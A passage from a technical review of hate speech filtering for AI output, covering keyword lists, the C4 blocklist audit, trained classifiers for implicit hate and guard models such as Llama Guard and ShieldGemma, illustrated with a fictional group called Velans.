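Some filters that use more than a word list still depend heavily on a few words. Twitch, a video streaming service, gives streamers AutoMod, a tool that uses machine learning to moderate live chat. In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) sent it messages from four research collections in private channels, with filtering set to the maximum. AutoMod removed 22% of the hateful messages overall, but only 6% and 7% of those in the two collections of implicit hate.

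To find out what AutoMod was responding to, the researchers took 110 offensive messages it had missed, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the names of groups with slurs for the same groups. AutoMod then removed all 110. The opinions in the messages had not changed, so the slurs must have triggered the removals.

The researchers also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write educational or supportive sentences containing 20 sensitive expressions that were not slurs. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the maximum. The researchers picked these few expressions by hand, so the percentages do not describe ordinary chat. They still show that AutoMod had trouble telling hostile uses of a word from harmless ones, even though Twitch's policy allows some otherwise prohibited words in an empowering context.

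In a further experiment, AutoMod blocked 35 of 100 hateful messages, and it blocked the same 35 when Shukla and colleagues mixed in 100 harmless messages. They conclude that AutoMod takes no account of the conversation. That may be true, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The added messages were not replies that changed what the hateful ones meant, so even a filter that considered context would have had little reason to decide differently.

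### What a word list removed from C4

The best-documented word list of this kind was used to filter training data. C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a collection of English web pages from April 2019 that developers used to train language models such as T5. Its creators discarded any page that contained a word from a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list originally kept such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the collection with and without this filter to see what it had removed.

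Without the list, the collection had 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens, which are words and punctuation marks. With it, there were 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens. The list therefore removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. A removed page had about 1,400 tokens on average, compared with about 430 for a page that stayed. The definition of f predicts a difference in this direction, because a longer text has more chances to contain an entry. If each word had the same small, independent probability p of being on the list, the probability of removing a page of n words would be

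1 − (1 − p)^n

Real words are not independent, and some obscene pages may simply be long. But the formula explains why a list that works acceptably on short chat messages can wrongly flag a much larger share of long documents. A chatbot's thorough answer to a medical question is more likely to be wrongly flagged than a short one.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 clusters by their vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other clusters dealt with science, medicine, law or politics. Mentions of sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than mentions of any other identity they examined. In a sample they read, 22% of the removed pages mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or not sexual, and several of these discussed same-sex relationships.

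The researchers also estimated which variety of English each page used. The list removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. A statistical model trained on tweets assigned these labels, so they are uncertain for any one page and do not establish who wrote it, but the gap is too large to dismiss. After the filtering, only 0.07% of the remaining pages were in African American English.

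The audit measures the list's damage to other text, not its recall on hate speech, since C4's creators were trying to remove obscenity as well as hatred. Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to build web text datasets.

Not all developers followed that advice. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and their training data. They found that the developers of T5, Falcon and Google's Gemma had used word lists or similar rules, and that several others had used toxicity classifiers. For ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of how the developers had filtered harmful text. They then ran several filters over new web pages. The C4 list removed 4.2% of sentences that named Western women and 2.3% of those that named Western men. A list of slurs removed only about 0.5% of either,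 so the damage depends largely on what the people who wrote the list were trying to exclude.

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, found a similar pattern for transgender people. They collected 72,659 sentences that at least one of four filters had flagged. The C4 list had flagged 76.8% of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The slur list had flagged mentions of cisgender people slightly more often, because it contained no vocabulary specific to transgender people. It therefore doesn't flag harmless uses of such vocabulary, but it will also miss abuse that uses it.

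In the same study, all four filters (two lists and two classifiers) passed 2,948 sentences that the guard model MD-Judge put in its category for toxic and demeaning content. MD-Judge also makes mistakes, so this is not a count of missed hate. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters had flagged. The researchers deliberately included many sentences on which filters and guard models disagreed, so this percentage is probably not typical of web text.

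### Testing a model with its own list

Suppose a provider blocks every answer containing a term from a keyword list, then searches the delivered answers for the same terms to check compliance with a rule against discrimination. The service will score 100%, because the filter has already removed everything the test could find. This score doesn't show whether the delivered answers contain implicit hate.

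The Chinese standard avoids this trap by testing unfiltered output. A list can still make a model look better than it is. Let π be the true share of answers that break the rules, r the list's recall, and φ the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. The list then gives a failure rate of

rπ + φ(1 − π)

This is lower than the true rate π whenever the list misses more violations than it raises false alarms. For example, if 150 of 1,000 answers break the rules, the true pass rate is 85%, which is below the standard's threshold. If only 60 of the 150 contain a listed word and there are no false alarms, the list gives a pass rate of 94%. With 90 false alarms, it would give the correct rate of 85%, although 90 of its 150 flags would be on answers that break no rules.

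The standard's manual check is valuable here because a good technical result cannot make up for a poor manual one. Human readers can catch the other 90 answers if they recognise them, but they may well not recognise irony and coded terms. Replacing the list with a classifier or a guard model may also add less independent evidence than expected. Stranisci and colleagues measured how closely three guard models agreed with the C4 list, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two of them, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, scored about 0.5.

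Another weakness is that the pass rate averages across all risks. A bank of 2,000 questions may contain as few as 50 on each kind of discrimination. With such a bank, a model that gives a discriminatory answer to every question about ethnicity, belief and gender, and answers everything else perfectly, fails only 150 questions. Its expected pass rate in a random sample is 92.5%, so it will usually pass. A model could fail all 20 questions on defamation of honour and lose only one percentage point. To learn how its model treats Velans, a provider would have to look at the results for each risk separately.

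The standard also tests whether a model refuses too much. It includes a bank of questions that a model should answer, on subjects including ethnicity, belief, gender and health, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of the questions sampled. A model that avoided all discussion of minorities would therefore risk failing. However, the test examines the model's refusals, so it might not reveal a keyword filter that blocked the answers afterwards.

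### What lists are good for

Providers have sensible reasons to keep using keyword lists. A standard matching algorithm can search a text for 10,000 entries in a single pass, in a tiny fraction of the time a language model needs to write the text. It runs on a phone without a network connection and requires no labelled examples. Its speed matters on services such as Twitch, where messages have to appear almost at once.

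Lists are also easy to audit. When a keyword filter blocks an answer, the operator can find the entry responsible, count how many harmless answers it has blocked, and delete it. Operators cannot correct a classifier this directly. The compilers of the C4 list published it, which helped researchers find its faults. By contrast, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that most developers of recent models do not release their filtering methods.

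Smith's criticism of Ofcom suggests that word lists also have a legal advantage, though he is not defending them. He argues that when the law makes platforms remove posts, users should be able to foresee which posts are at risk, and that they can't do so when platforms are told to strike an "appropriate balance" between precision and recall. A firm rule would meet that requirement even if it were disproportionate in other ways, and a published list is about as firm as a rule can be. A user can check whether "weeding" is on it and object if it is.

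The strongest practical argument for keyword lists is that operators can add new words quickly. If a slur for Velans appears on Monday, an operator can block it that afternoon, while a classifier may need new examples and retraining. The Chinese standard reflects this difference in pace by calling for weekly updates to keywords but only monthly updates to test questions. An operator who learns of the river code can add that too, preferably with an instruction to send matches to a reviewer along with the user's question, because some matches will be about people who live by a river.

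## Classifiers trained on labelled human posts

Unlike a keyword list, a classifier can respond to combinations of words, such as "Velans" and "weeding" in an argument about immigration. The combinations it learns depend on the labelled posts it was trained on.

### From words to a probability

Many hate speech classifiers use an encoder, a neural network that turns a text into lists of numbers called vectors. The best known is BERT, which Google released in 2018. It learned general patterns of English by predicting hidden words. RoBERTa, DeBERTa and HateBERT are based on it.

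The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector for each. The encoder then updates every token's vector using the vectors of the others, so "weeding" ends up with different numbers beside "tomatoes" than beside "Velans". It combines the results into one vector for the whole text, h. A last layer turns h into a probability that the text is hateful:

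p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and usually adjusts the encoder too. It does this by reducing a loss, which measures how far p is from the human label y (1 for hateful, 0 for harmless):

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Suppose annotators labelled the weeding remark hateful. If the classifier gives it a probability p of 0.2 of being hateful, the loss is 1.61; if p is 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The training program calculates how each number in the network affects the loss, changes them all slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over thousands of examples. After training, the classifier flags any text whose p exceeds a threshold, often 0.5.

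The classifier can reduce its loss by using any feature that tends to accompany the label, so it doesn't have to learn why a text is hateful. If 1,000 training posts mention Velans and 800 of them are hateful, a classifier that considered only the name would minimize its loss by giving each of those posts a probability of 0.8. It would then flag "A Velan won the baking prize." Real classifiers use the other words too, but a name that appears mostly in hateful posts still raises the probability.

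*Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues) reports signs of this in a recent classifier. The classifier gave "They are stupid" a hate probability of 0.41. When the sentence named a group instead, the probability rose to between 0.53 and 0.69, depending on the group. Some increase is right, because an insult to a named group is more clearly hateful, but the wording does not explain the differences between groups. The test used a handful of sentences, so it only illustrates the problem.

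Classifiers can also use profanity as a shortcut. According to *Latent Hatred*, expletives appear in about 70% and 74% of the hateful posts in two older Twitter collections, whose compilers had searched for offensive terms. A classifier can do well on such collections largely by detecting swearing, but it will then have little basis for recognising hateful remarks that are politely worded.

### Latent Hatred

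*Latent Hatred* was an attempt to supply better examples, and only 3.2% of its hateful tweets contain expletives. The researchers downloaded 4.7 million tweets that US hate groups had posted between 2015 and 2017, then used word lists and an existing classifier to remove openly abusive ones. Three crowd workers labelled each tweet in a sample, and all three agreed on only 45.6% of the tweets. The majority vote produced 933 explicitly hateful tweets, 4,909 implicitly hateful ones and 13,291 harmless ones.

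Trained assistants sorted the implicit tweets into six main categories. Three categories were rare, so the researchers trained a classifier on the first labels and had the assistants check tweets that it placed in those categories. They also added posts from two other collections. The table gives the size of each category and the share that their best classifier wrongly labelled as harmless.

| Category | Tweets at first | Tweets after enlargement | Missed |
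|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Incitement to violence | 1,176 | 1,269 | 36.3% |
| White grievance | 1,455 | 1,538 | 29.6% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | 1,032 | 1,133 | 23.3% |
| Inferiority | 241 | 863 | 12.3% |
| Irony | 134 | 797 | 9.3% |
| Threats and intimidation | 57 | 666 | 5.5% |

That classifier was a BERT model trained with extra examples that the researchers made by translating tweets into Russian and back. It had a precision of 0.678, a recall of 0.732 and an F1 of 0.704. A much simpler model that used only words and short phrases reached an F1 of 0.644, so vocabulary alone accounted for a good deal of the performance. Google's Perspective, which was not trained on these tweets, scored 0.552.

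The low miss rate for irony in the table may reflect where the tweets came from more than how easy irony is to detect. Irony is one of three categories that the researchers enlarged, and those three have the lowest miss rates. A classifier had picked out many of the added tweets, which probably made them easier for another classifier to recognise. The researchers also warn that borrowed posts can contain superficial clues.

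The researchers also read 100 hateful tweets that the classifier had missed and looked for the causes, which sometimes overlapped. One cause, found in 25% of the tweets, was the way a tweet framed a person or group, as when a headline about a crime mentions only the culprits' religion. Another, found in 19%, was the relation between clauses. For example, in "I like him, and he isn't Velan", the reader has to supply "because". The other causes included colloquial or idiomatic wording (17%), coded symbols (15%), irony (15%), common-sense knowledge (11%) and metaphor (7%).

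It would be a mistake to conclude that metaphor is easier to detect than irony. These percentages describe the misses, and a device can be rare among the misses simply because it is rare. To find how often the classifier misses a device, one also needs to know how common the device is:

miss rate for a device = overall miss rate × (its share of misses / its share of hateful texts)

The classifier missed 26.8% of the hateful tweets overall. It would have missed about 13% of the metaphors if metaphor occurred in 14% of the hateful tweets, but about 94% if metaphor occurred in only 2%. The researchers did not count metaphors among the tweets the classifier caught, so the sample is useful for listing difficulties but not for ranking them.

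The false alarms are consistent with the shortcuts described above. The classifier flagged too many tweets that named ethnic or religious groups, particularly by labelling them as stereotypes. It also tended to label any discussion of diversity as white grievance, and to associate controversial topics such as war with incitement.

### How rare implicit hate is, and how far recall falls

Ocampo, Sviridova and colleagues (2023), in *An In-depth Analysis of Implicit and Subtle Hate Speech Messages*, combined texts from seven collections and relabelled the hateful ones. They distinguished implicit hate from "subtle" hate, which relies on literal meaning but expresses it in a roundabout way, such as through circumlocution, negation or unusual word order. A message can be one without the other. For example, a long, courteous sentence about the law that ends with a slur is subtle but explicit.

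Of the 11,247 hateful messages, 1,238 (11%) were implicit and 260 (2.3%) were subtle. The researchers chose sources in which they expected to find implicit hate, so these shares are not estimates for the internet as a whole. The boundary between implicit and explicit hate is also uncertain. The researchers took 617 messages labelled implicit in *Latent Hatred*, and their own annotators labelled 317 of them explicit.

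Ocampo and colleagues trained four classifiers to sort messages into harmless, explicit and implicit. Recall was 80–88% for explicit hate but only 37–42% for implicit hate. When they did the same for subtle hate, recall was 3–10%. That test contained only 39 subtle messages, so each one changes recall by more than two percentage points.

The three-way task makes the results look worse than they would be for a moderator. A classifier that labels an implicit message "explicit" has made an error, but a filter would still stop the message. When the researchers reduced the task to hateful or harmless, their best classifier for implicit messages had an F1 of 0.67 for implicit hate and 0.85 for explicit hate. This gap is smaller than in the three-way task but still large.

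That classifier was trained with thousands of extra implicit examples, which the researchers produced by substituting words, translating messages into another language and back (back-translation), and generating new messages with GPT-2. These raised its recall on implicit hate from 38% to 56%. Another classifier reached 65% recall with back-translation alone, but its precision was about 40%, so most of the messages it labelled as implicit hate were not implicit hate.

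One linguist also tagged every implicit message with the devices it used. Irony appeared in 22%, humiliation in 9.3% and metaphor in 7.5%. Because the tags cover all the implicit messages, they can show whether a device was more common among the misses, which the 100 misses from *Latent Hatred* could not. Readers had to draw an inference in 59% of all the implicit messages and 53% of the misses, so inference alone did not make a message harder to catch. The exception was knowledge from outside the text, which was needed for 16% of all the implicit messages and 24% of the misses. The classifier missed about 82 messages in the test, so the excess is roughly seven messages. This is slight evidence, but it is consistent with the coded symbols and framed headlines in the earlier study.

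### Training on the implied meaning

For each implicit tweet in *Latent Hatred*, two annotators wrote down the target group and what the tweet implied about it. For the weeding remark, they might have written "Velans are a nuisance." Later researchers used such statements for contrastive training, which moves the vectors of related texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. *Generalizable Implicit Hate Speech Detection using Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Park and Han, 2022) presents one such method, ImpCon. *Focal Inferential Infusion Coupled with Tractable Density Discrimination for Implicit Hate Detection* (2023) uses the same basic idea.

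The program encodes a tweet as h and its implied statement as h⁺. A common form of the contrastive loss is

L = −log [ e^(s(h, h⁺)/τ) / Σ_j e^(s(h, h_j)/τ) ]

Here s measures the similarity of two vectors. The sum runs over all the statements in the batch, including the right one, and τ controls how heavily the loss penalises near misses. Training reduces this loss along with the ordinary one. If training works, the weeding remark ends up near "Velans are a nuisance" and far from advice about dandelions. The trained classifier takes only the tweet as input.

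Kim, Jin and colleagues, in *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning*, report that earlier contrastive methods had no significant advantage over training with the ordinary loss. They attribute this to choosing the contrasting texts at random, which gives the classifier too little practice with hard cases. Their method, LAHN, selects hard cases instead. For example, it might contrast the weeding remark with a real complaint about weeds.

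### Linking the target to its context

*AmpleHate* (Lee, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on how people read implicit hate. A reader first identifies whom a sentence is about, then considers how the rest of the sentence bears on them. The classifier similarly finds explicit and implicit targets, then uses attention to relate them to the context.

Attention is a way of deciding how much each word should contribute. In its standard form, the program compares the target's vector t with the vector x_i of every word, gives each word a weight, and adds up the weighted vectors:

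a_i = e^(t·x_i/√d) / Σ_j e^(t·x_j/√d)

r = Σ_i a_i x_i

The number d is the length of the vectors. In the weeding remark, a well-trained classifier would give "weeding" a large weight when t stands for "Velans". The method then adds information about this relation to the vector for the whole text, so other words are less likely to obscure it.

*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with two other encoder-based methods, HateBERT and ConPrompt, on two English and two Chinese collections, and found that it performed better. Each method was trained on at most 400 hateful and 400 harmless examples, a realistic number for an operator dealing with a new kind of abuse. However, the classifiers were trained and tested on the same collections, so the comparison does not show whether the advantage holds for posts from elsewhere.

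### Larger encoders

Cheremetiev and colleagues took a simpler approach. They further trained embedding models on hate speech, without supplying implied statements or background information. Embedding models are encoders trained on large, varied collections of text to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.

They also tested the classifiers on collections not used in training. SBIC contains posts from Reddit and Twitter, DynaHate contains posts that people wrote to fool a classifier, and ToxiGen contains statements about minorities generated by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model. The table gives macro F1 scores out of 100 for classifiers trained on *Latent Hatred*. ConPrompt is a contrastive method that learns from machine-written statements, NV-Embed is the largest embedding model they tried, and Llama3-8B is a general language model of similar size.

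| Classifier | *Latent Hatred* | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ImpCon, with BERT | 78.4 | 54.6 | 59.4 | 59.6 |
| LAHN, with RoBERTa | 80.6 | 64.0 | 49.5 | 64.5 |
| ConPrompt | 77.8 | 67.9 | 59.3 | – |
| Llama3-8B | 78.4 | 60.1 | 54.2 | 63.4 |
| NV-Embed | 81.2 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 84.8 |

These classifiers score within four points of each other on tweets like those they were trained on. On datasets they were not trained on, ImpCon's score drops by about 19 to 24 points and LAHN's by about 16 to 31. NV-Embed's drops much less, and it scores higher on ToxiGen than on the tweets.

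Llama3-8B did no better than the older methods, so size alone does not explain this result. NV-Embed may do better because its developers trained it specifically to represent the meaning of whole texts. It may also have been trained on some of the test posts. Cheremetiev and colleagues found no mention of these collections in the embedding models' documentation, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

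The advantage also depends on the training examples. When the researchers trained NV-Embed on SBIC and tested it on *Latent Hatred*, it scored 66.4, about the same as ConPrompt's 66.3. On ToxiGen, it still scored well above LAHN, with 84.0 against 69.9. The comparisons with older methods are approximate because the older methods' scores come from earlier papers. ImpCon's score on SBIC, for example, was 60.7 in one paper and 54.6 in another.

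### Supplying background knowledge

*Latent Hatred* reports no improvement from adding facts from two databases, Wikidata and ConceptNet, to supply the outside knowledge a classifier may need to catch some remarks. A database can identify the river in "our friends from the river", but will not contain what the neighbours mean by the phrase.

Brook and Markov asked a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to write neutral background for each tweet as a whole. They left hate speech out of the prompt so that the background would be less likely to reveal the tweet's label. The best of their four methods encoded the tweet and the background separately, then gave both vectors to a classifier. This raised macro F1 on *Latent Hatred* from 0.72 to 0.75. Facts from the ConceptNet database alone raised it to 0.74.

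Adding the background also caused new errors. The classifier missed 158 hateful tweets that it had caught without the background, some of them openly violent, apparently because a calm explanation made the whole input look descriptive. It also flagged 187 harmless tweets that it had previously passed. One warned against joining an extremist movement. The background described the movement's hateful ideas, and the classifier seems to have attributed them to the tweet's author.

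In a similar experiment, Cheremetiev and colleagues added background information from another language model and emotion analysis to a BERT-type classifier. The best combination raised macro F1 from 77.1 to 77.8. Neither team tested whether the gains hold on a dataset the classifier wasn't trained on.

Wang and colleagues supply background only where it seems necessary. Their system first sorts posts into those whose meaning is plain, those that allude to a particular group or event, and those that depend on missing context. A small classifier handles the plain ones. For allusions, a language model writes an explanation, which the system adds to the post before classifying it. For missing context, a language model follows written instructions that were revised using other prompts after mistakes on training examples.

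This is a sensible way to save computing time, and the researchers report that the system did better overall than earlier methods, though one rival beat it on a few measures. But the part that handles allusions also trains on the test posts, using labels guessed by an earlier version of the classifier. No human labels for those posts leak into the training, but the scores still come from a classifier that has already adapted to the test posts, whereas an output filter has to judge each answer as it arrives.

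### Naming the device and marking the words

A language model that can define irony may still not apply that definition to a particular post. *Cracking the Code* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the model descriptions of six devices with every post: irony, metaphor, pun, idiom, abbreviation and argot, which is the private vocabulary of a group. A simple classifier then works from the model's internal vectors. The paper calls this approach coding classification, but the system does not decide which device a post uses.

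With one 7-billion-parameter model, the best arrangement raised F1 on *Latent Hatred* from 0.628 to 0.703. However, the researchers tried 21 arrangements, so the best score is partly luck. Fifteen beat the version without descriptions and six did worse. With another model, adding all the available information to the post at once lowered F1 from 0.580 to 0.427. The descriptions can probably help, but an operator would have to test them with the model it uses. The researchers trained and tested on each collection separately, so the results do not show whether the gain holds for posts from other sources.

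In *Implicit Hate Target Span Identification in Zero- and Few-Shot Settings*, Boudraa, Favre and Urena (2025) trained encoders to find the words that convey hostility. The encoders label each token as the beginning of a relevant phrase, the inside of one, or outside any. In "Velans are taking all the jobs", they should mark "Velans" and "jobs". The best encoder, RoBERTa-Large, reached an F1 of 72.5 on *Latent Hatred* and 75.8 on SBIC.

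These scores measure agreement with a GPT model, which produced the phrase labels because the collections had none. They do not show that marking phrases helps a classifier find more hate. Marked phrases could still help a moderator see what a remark is about, though the phrase to mark in the river remark would look harmless.

### When the language changes

A set of labelled posts stays fixed while people invent new codes and give old words new meanings. "Gammon", for example, a word for a kind of ham, became a British political insult. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 language models and moderation tools handle such changes.

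The researchers first tested models on 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. Most models were worse at identifying hateful posts from later years. GPT-4o performed best, but its F1 score for the hateful class fell from 0.762 on posts from 2017 to 0.603 on posts from 2022. The researchers suggest that models rely too much on older associations between words.

Much of that decline probably has a duller cause. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, identified no hateful posts correctly in any year. If it called everything harmless, its F1 for the harmless class would depend only on the share q of posts that were harmless:

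F1 = 2q / (1 + q)

Its scores of 0.671 in 2017 and 0.828 in 2022 then imply that the hateful share of the sample fell from about half to about 29%. That fall alone would lower precision. With its 2017 error rates, GPT-4o would have scored about 0.64 in 2022. Only the remaining drop, to 0.603, could be due to changing language, though other differences between the years might also explain it.

The second test better isolates the effect of new words. It uses 341 pairs of sentences that have the same meaning and differ only in that the second contains a recent word, such as "doomscrolling", so a good detector should give both the same label. Six of the 20 models labelled the two sentences differently in more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o did so in 9.4% and Perspective in 2.9%. A model that gives every sentence the same label would score 0%, so a low figure is not always a good sign.

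Di Bonaventura and colleagues compared the models' rankings in these two tests with their rankings on four fixed collections, including *Latent Hatred*. The rank correlations, which run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones, were between −0.31 and 0.19, and all the 90% confidence intervals included zero. An operator therefore has no reason to assume that models with high scores on fixed tests handle change better, though the results don't establish that they handle it worse. A provider that chose a filter for its score on tweets from 2017 would still need to test it on current language.

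### From posts to chatbot answers

Human posts are useful for finding out what classifiers handle poorly, such as codes, allusions and unstated links between clauses. A chatbot can use the same devices, so classifiers are worth testing for these weaknesses on its answers too. The recall figures from human posts do not carry over to those answers. NV-Embed, trained only on tweets, did well on ToxiGen's machine-written statements, which is somewhat encouraging, but those are short remarks about minorities, unlike a chatbot's answer to a manager's question about hiring.

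Length alone could make a hostile remark harder to detect in AI-generated text. The tweets in Brook and Markov's experiment averaged 17 tokens, so one hostile phrase made up much of the input. In a long answer about town planning, the weeding remark might be one sentence in twenty, and an encoder that averages its token vectors would give it about a twentieth of the weight. The encoder they used also accepts at most 384 tokens, so an operator would have to split a longer answer, which could separate the weeding remark from the paragraph that shows it isn't about gardening.

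## Guard models and prompted language models as moderators

A classifier learns the rules its annotators followed only from their labels, so an operator who changes the rules must get new labels and retrain it. With a guard model, the operator writes the rules and supplies them with each answer to be checked.

### From a policy to a verdict

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic design of a guard model from Meta. The input has four parts: a policy divided into numbered categories, an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's, the conversation, and the required output format. The model's first token is "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the categories that the text violates.

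Before producing that first token, the model calculates a score for every token it could produce. If u is the score for "unsafe" and v the score for "safe", the guard model's score for the text is

s = exp(u) / (exp(u) + exp(v))

Suppose the answer about Velans who "make wonderful drivers" gets u = 1 and v = 2. Then s = 2.72 / (2.72 + 7.39), or 0.27. With this s, a filter with a threshold of 0.5 passes the answer, and one with a threshold of 0.2 flags it. s depends only on the difference between u and v, because the formula equals 1 / (1 + exp(v − u)), the same curve that the last layer of a classifier uses.

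Lowering the threshold helps only if implicit hate scores higher than ordinary text. If the weeding remark and a tip about dandelions both score 0.05, no threshold will separate them.

Google's ShieldGemma team uses a more general formula in *ShieldGemma* (2024), with "Yes" and "No" as the two tokens:

s = (exp(u/T) + α) / (exp(u/T) + exp(v/T) + 2α)

Here u and v are the log probabilities of the two tokens. A larger T or α moves scores towards 0.5. The team set T = 1 and α = 0, which gives the simpler formula. With T = 2, the score in the example would rise from 0.27 to 0.38, so a threshold chosen under one setting may be wrong under another.

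Some services return only a model's text, so an operator who uses a general-purpose language model as the judge may have no probability s to compare with a threshold. The operator can ask the model to rate the text with a number, but the model generates that number as part of its output, and it may not match s.

### What the policies count as hate

A guard model can pass a demeaning answer because it misses its meaning or because its policy allows it. The policies of four guard models differ enough for the second explanation to matter. The Llama Guard row describes the original 2023 version.

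| Guard model | How the policy describes hate | Names dehumanisation? | Names stereotype? | Reasons before the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Advocating discrimination, slurs, hateful sentiments | No | No | No |
| ShieldGemma | Attacks on identity, including dehumanising, belittling and vilifying | Yes | No | No |
| Qwen3Guard | One item in a list of "unethical acts", with stereotype, insults and discrimination | No | Yes | No |
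| gpt-oss-safeguard | Whatever the operator writes | Operator decides | Operator decides | Yes |

All four can take the user's prompt together with the chatbot's answer, so in principle they can catch the remark about drivers. None of the three fixed policies mentions humiliation by name. ShieldGemma's "belittling" comes closest, and it covers "For a Velan, she writes almost like an educated person" quite well. A careful human moderator applying Llama Guard's policy might pass that sentence, since it contains no slur, advocates nothing and sounds friendly. The same policy counts statements that "contain slurs" as violations, so if read literally, it would also catch a Velan who quotes a slur to complain about it.

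The ShieldGemma paper includes "belittling" in its taxonomy's definition of hate speech. Its example instruction for the model uses a shorter version, which prohibits content that "expresses, incites, or promotes hate". An operator who copies that instruction gives the model a policy without the word most relevant to humiliation. The training labels may make up for the omission, because three people rated each training example and judged answers in the context of the user's message.

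The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen team, 2025) puts hate speech in the same category as defamation, extremism and offensive language. The category covers a wide range of remarks, but a reviewer can't tell from its name alone whether the model found a stereotype or a threat.

Qwen3Guard also has a third verdict, "controversial", which the operator can treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). To produce training examples for this verdict, the Qwen team trained models on different proportions of safe and unsafe texts, then marked the texts that the models classified differently. "Controversial" therefore means that a text lies near the models' boundary between safe and unsafe. A remark that both models classified as safe would not be marked, even if Velans and their neighbours disagreed bitterly about it.

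The fourth model, gpt-oss-safeguard, applies a policy the operator supplies instead of a fixed one. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how the model takes the policy and a text, reasons about how the policy applies, and then gives a verdict. An operator could put a definition of humiliating remarks in the policy, with the praise for the Velan writer as an example, and revise it without retraining the model.

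A better policy does not guarantee better verdicts. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard on a collection that OpenAI had labelled under its own rules. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all thresholds and is 1 for a perfect detector. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own policy, 0.847 with OpenAI's categories, and 0.872 with two to four examples added for each category. The examples helped more than the category descriptions, so it may help to give a guard model examples of implicit hate as well as a definition.

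### Asking for the implied claim

A guard model that gives its verdict first has to label "wonderful drivers" as "unsafe" without writing out what the phrase implies. The operator can instead split the task into two prompts. The first asks what the answer implies about Velans, given the manager's question. A good response would be "Velans are unsuited to senior jobs." The second prompt supplies the policy, the conversation and this claim, and asks for a verdict. The claim states the hostile meaning explicitly, which guard models handle better.

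ShieldGemma's instruction asks the model to answer "Yes" or "No" and then to "walk through step by step". The score comes from the first token, so any reasoning that follows does not affect it.

Stating the implied claim first can introduce new errors. A model that fails to recognize the river code may interpret "Our friends from the river have been round again" as describing a pleasant visit. This makes the remark look even more innocent at the second step, much as neutral background did in Brook and Markov's experiment. The first step can also exaggerate a claim, for example by turning "Velans raise crime" into "all Velans are criminals", so that the second step judges a stronger claim than the original.

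The worst error is probably an invented implication. When asked what the landlady's remark about weeding implies about her Velan tenants, a model may supply an insult because the question seems to call for one. Suppose a service produces ten demeaning answers for every 1,000 harmless ones. The two-step method catches eight of the ten, but it also flags 5% of the harmless answers because it invents a hostile implication for them. It then flags 58 answers, 50 of them wrongly. Asking the model to quote the words that support the implication, and to give the most plausible innocent reading, should remove some of these false alarms, though a fluent model can argue for an invented reading too.

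Several hate detection systems use step-by-step reasoning, including HARE (cited in *LLM-C3MOD*, 2025), but it does not help every model. In *Profanity as a cue* (March 2026), Ye, Song and colleagues asked language models to label texts from REACT, a multilingual collection, either directly or after writing a short explanation. For hateful texts without profanity, writing the explanation first raised recall from 0.57 to 0.69 for Llama 3.1 but lowered it from 0.77 to 0.53 for Gemma 3. Recall changed less for the two Qwen 3 models, from 0.64 to 0.65 and from 0.74 to 0.68.

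These results are weak evidence about how well implied-claim prompting works, because the instruction told the models to check for profanity before deciding about hate. That may have drawn their attention to profanity, which these texts lacked. A fair test would compare the same model with and without a question about the implied meaning, on both harmless and hateful texts.

Reviewers also need to check a model's written reasoning against the conversation, even when it gives a persuasive explanation for a flag. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the models' reasoning can contain invented content, including language that does not reflect the policy they received.

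*xList-Hate* (2026) discusses a related method, which breaks the definition of hate into separate checks. For the praise of the Velan writer, one check might be whether the remark concerns ethnicity, and another whether it assigns Velans a lower standing. This leaves the model less room for interpretation than an open question does, and the operator can find out which check failed. But the checks don't supply facts that the model lacks.

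### Supplying names and codes

Inan and colleagues acknowledge that Llama Guard's common-sense knowledge is limited by its training data, and the ShieldGemma team acknowledges that language models may struggle with implicit harm in particular cultures. The operator can add missing knowledge about coded terms to the prompt. For example, a note might explain that some townspeople use "our friends from the river" to accuse Velans of theft, but that the phrase is harmless in conversations about people who live by the river.

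An operator can add such a note as quickly as a new keyword, and can use it to explain when the phrase is harmless, which a keyword list doesn't allow. The guard model may still apply the note too widely. The note also becomes outdated when people stop using the code or start using it to mock those who invented it.

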